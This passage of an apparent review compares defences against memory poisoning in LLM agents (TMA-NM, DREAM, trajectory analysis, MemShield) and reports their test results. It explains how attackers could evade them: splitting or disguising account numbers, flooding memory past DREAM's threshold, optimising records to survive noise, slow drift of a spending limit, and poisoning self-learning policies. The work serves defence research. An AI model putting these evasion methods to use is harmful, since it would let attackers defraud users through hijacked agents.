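Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controls trusted sources and makes them confirm a false value. The attack never succeeded with one compromised source, but it succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero. When the same organisation ran both compromised sources, the attack also succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor counted them separately, but never if it accounted for the connection.

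In these tests, a tool confirms a false value. An attacker who controls a trusted tool could more simply have it supply the false account number itself, which would give the record a trusted origin. Under the published rule, the monitor checks for confirmation only if an untrusted record influenced the payment, so it would let the payment through without a second source or the employee's approval.

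Louck acknowledges that a compromised channel's output gets the wrong label, but says that requiring two sources limits the damage from any single compromise. This is true only for values that originally came from outside. A firm could require two sources for every large payment, wherever the account number came from, but this would cause more interruptions.

### How TMA-NM performed

The main test compared five approaches on eight language models from six companies. Lineage defences track the earlier records each new record came from. Single-session flow control tracks untrusted data within a session but assumes long-term memory is clean.

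| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed | Legitimate, unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck reimplemented the rival defences as simplified, fixed rules. Single-session flow control gets exactly the same results as no defence because its rule lets everything in memory through. The comparison therefore shows the effects of each rule more than how well the original products work.

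TMA-NM also stopped four published attacks, including MemoryGraft, in all 1,152 trials. Without a defence, their combined success rate was 38.2%. The success rate stayed at zero when Louck ran TMA-NM on top of Mem0, which rewrote records but did not remove the origin labels.

Some of the attackers knew how TMA-NM works and added forged bank or finance approvals to their text. These attacks also failed, but even against an undefended agent they were only about half as effective as blatant ones (22.2% versus 43.8%). A better-informed attacker might target a weakness that Louck describes. The monitor has to identify which record supplied the account number, and in this part of the study it did so by comparing text. An attacker could evade this by disguising the number or by splitting it across several records for the agent to reassemble.

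Agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks with or without the defence. When Louck removed the option of confirming untrusted values through trusted sources, the figure fell to 77%. How much the defence would disrupt a firm's work depends on how often the firm has two independent sources for an ordinary action, which Louck did not measure. When it doesn't have two, somebody has to approve the action.

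*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar defence, which bases a record's authority on the platform's own metadata and checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. The paper's tests include 1,046 scenarios derived from runs of the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Repairing a memory that is already poisoned

TMA-NM has to label records as they arrive, so it can't help with a memory full of old, unlabelled ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes a way to repair such a memory. Their method, DREAM, gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight at retrieval. The agent gradually stops retrieving a record as its weight falls, without anyone having to delete it.

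To find suspicious records, DREAM adds random noise to each record's vector and computes a stability score R. It marks a record as suspicious if

R < μ − 0.8σ

where μ is the average score of all the records in memory and σ is their standard deviation. DREAM repeats this several times, and suspicion grows if a record keeps failing and halves each time it passes. With the settings for EHRAgent, a fully suspicious record that has never proved useful loses almost 99% of its weight in one round.

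Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against AgentPoison and MINJA. The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini, with attack success first and accuracy on ordinary questions second. A-MemGuard is an earlier defence that works out what the agent would do with each retrieved record and discards records that would lead it to act differently from the majority.

| Attack and agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
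|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, EHRAgent (eICU) | 100% / 70.8% | 65.2% / 73.9% | 2.1% / 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, ReAct-StrategyQA | 60.0% / 26.2% | 7.0% / 47.0% | 0.0% / 61.2% |
| MINJA, EHRAgent (eICU) | 90.7% / 69.5% | 14.4% / 58.3% | 1.6% / 77.0% |
| MINJA, ReAct-StrategyQA | 90.8% / 28.5% | 68.6% / 20.4% | 12.0% / 58.4% |

Other defences outperformed DREAM in some cases. In the last row, a language model that screened retrieved records stopped every attack, with an accuracy of 52.5%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the AgentPoison test on ReAct-StrategyQA with a different embedding model, DREAM reduced attack success to 2.0% with an accuracy of 36.5%, while a simple text classifier reduced it to 1.5% with an accuracy of 50.5%.

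The best results also depend on settings that a defender would have to guess. The DREAM column for AgentPoison uses the settings that gave the highest accuracy when Liu and colleagues tried different values on the same agents. With poorer settings, accuracy on ReAct-StrategyQA fell below 40%.

It isn't clear why DREAM works as well as it does. Two of the three terms in R measure the similarity between a record's vector before and after the noise. One is the similarity itself and the other is exp(2 × (similarity − 1)), which increases with it. The second therefore can't separate poisoned records from genuine ones any better than the first, yet Liu and colleagues report that it does. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the similarity also depends only on chance and the vector's length, not on what the record means.

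### What if most records are malicious?

DREAM assumes only a small fraction of the records are poisoned, because it compares each one with the average. The example below uses invented scores of 2.5 for every genuine record and 2.0 for every poisoned one.

| Share of records poisoned | Average score | Threshold | Are poisoned records suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.45 | 2.33 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.05 | Yes |
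| 70% | 2.15 | 1.97 | No |

The poisoned records lower the average score, and when they make up 70% of the total, the threshold is below their score. In this simplified case, the defence fails once about 61% of the records are poisoned. Real scores vary within each group, so the defence would probably start missing some poisoned records at a lower percentage.

An attacker could reach that share in a small memory. In the original MINJA experiments, about 58% of the records in EHRAgent's memory may have been poisoned. Liu and colleagues planted between 4 and 64 records in the same agent's memory, and attack success was lowest with DREAM throughout that range. They describe 64 records as a large proportion, but that depends on how many genuine records the memory already held. Sixty-four would be 8% of the total if it held 700 and 94% if it held four.

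A completely clean memory has the opposite problem, because the defence can penalise genuine records. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of these records fall below the threshold in any one round. Most should recover in later rounds, but the published rule restores a record's weight only if the record has also proved useful in past tasks. Taken literally, the rule would gradually reduce the weight of genuine records that the agent rarely needs, such as a note about an allergy. Liu and colleagues' plots show genuine records keeping nearly all their weight, so their program may be less strict than the published rule. They report accuracy but not how many genuine records were lost.

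None of these attackers knew about DREAM. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew about it could design records to stay stable under noise, but they consider this difficult because the attacker would need to see inside the defender's monitoring. That seems too optimistic now that the method is public. AgentPoison's attacker already optimises text against an embedding model and could also optimise it for stability. Doing so would be harder for MINJA's attacker, who can only ask questions.

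### Attacks that no single step reveals

DREAM and TMA-NM both examine stored records, but a defence can also watch how the agent behaves over time. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of interactions with an agent that has memory. The Regina researcher described the study in The Conversation, and Stuff republished the article. The paper appeared in IEEE Access, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

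The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checking one step at a time could miss the last two until the attack took effect.

Slow drift is hard to catch because each change is small. Suppose an assistant may spend £100 without asking, and an attacker gets it to raise the limit in its notes by 10% in each of ten sessions. The limit ends up at £259, but a check that looks for sudden rises of more than 20% flags none of these changes. Comparing the latest limit with the original would reveal the problem.

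An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its earlier actions contain nothing unusual to detect. A tester who plants a false record, sees no effect and stops may wrongly conclude that the attack failed. Some trajectories also looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before the attack worked, so a return to normal behaviour is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

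The researchers recommend testing agents over whole sequences of interactions. This is good advice before release, but once an agent is deployed, the first clear sign of an attack may be the harmful action. The study used simulated trajectories, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. The two news accounts give no detection rates for the four types.

*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) presents a method that looks for a pattern in the order of an agent's tool calls. To email data to an attacker, some agents must first look up the attacker's address in memory. The method works only if this lookup is a visible tool call. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, so it would make no such call.

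### Where should a defence act?

A defence can filter records when the agent saves them, check them at retrieval, limit what the agent does with them, or leave the decision to the user. The table includes some results from earlier studies.

| Where it acts | Defence | What the attacker must be unable to do | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Trust score in the health-record study | Make a false record look trustworthy | With GPT-4o-mini, rejected all 23 records, including harmless ones |
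| Retrieval | Language model that judges each record | Make a false record look harmless | Allowed only 33.3% of legitimate actions when attack success was below 5% |
| Retrieval | A-MemGuard | Supply most of the retrieved records | Under MINJA, accuracy on EHRAgent (eICU) fell from 69.5% to 58.3% |
| Retrieval | DREAM | Fill most of the memory, or make records that survive the noise | Accuracy rose, but loss of genuine records not reported |
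| Action | TMA-NM | Forge origins, or compromise trusted sources | The user must approve unconfirmed actions |
| User review | CrAIBench's confirmation prompt | Persuade the user | GPT-4o completed 11 of 78 tasks instead of 68 |

In these tests, only TMA-NM faced an attacker who knew about the defence. The results for the other defences are therefore closer to a best case.

Filtering is hardest at the writing stage, because the filter must judge a record before anyone knows how the agent will use it. The July *MemPoison* benchmark found that such filters admit records that seem harmless but do damage when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. Existing prompt-injection defences also failed to cover the memory attacks in MPBench. Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what to save with a second screen at retrieval, and they report that this greatly reduces GhostWriter's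 success while keeping the agent useful.

A check at retrieval can take the user's request into account, but a well-disguised record still looks harmless. Louck had a language model score records for maliciousness and tried a range of thresholds. The strictest threshold stopped every laundered attack but also every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold that still allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

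Other retrieval checks use evidence beyond a record's wording. *MemShield* looks for signs of coordination, such as several records from the same writer or a burst of records within a short time. This is suited to catching an attacker who controls a few accounts and plants many records, but it would miss a single false record that resulted from one email. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour.

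Limiting an agent's actions has the strongest results because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a false record. But it protects only the actions it covers, so TMA-NM would not stop a travel assistant from recommending a fake company.

User review works best when the user knows something the agent doesn't. According to TechRadar, Forcepoint proposes holding back a new memory that conflicts with an old one until the user confirms it. This would flag Acme's new account number if the old one was in memory, but not a false number for a new supplier. Frequent requests for approval also make users more likely to agree without reading them.

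Some defences learn from the attacks they detect, which gives an attacker another memory to poison. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on one such defence, SED, which writes its own security policies after observing harmful behaviour. The attacker stages a genuine attack without directly accessing SED's memory, and SED responds with a policy so broad that it also blocks legitimate work. The policy can still block the original attack, so a test that measures only security would not reveal the problem.
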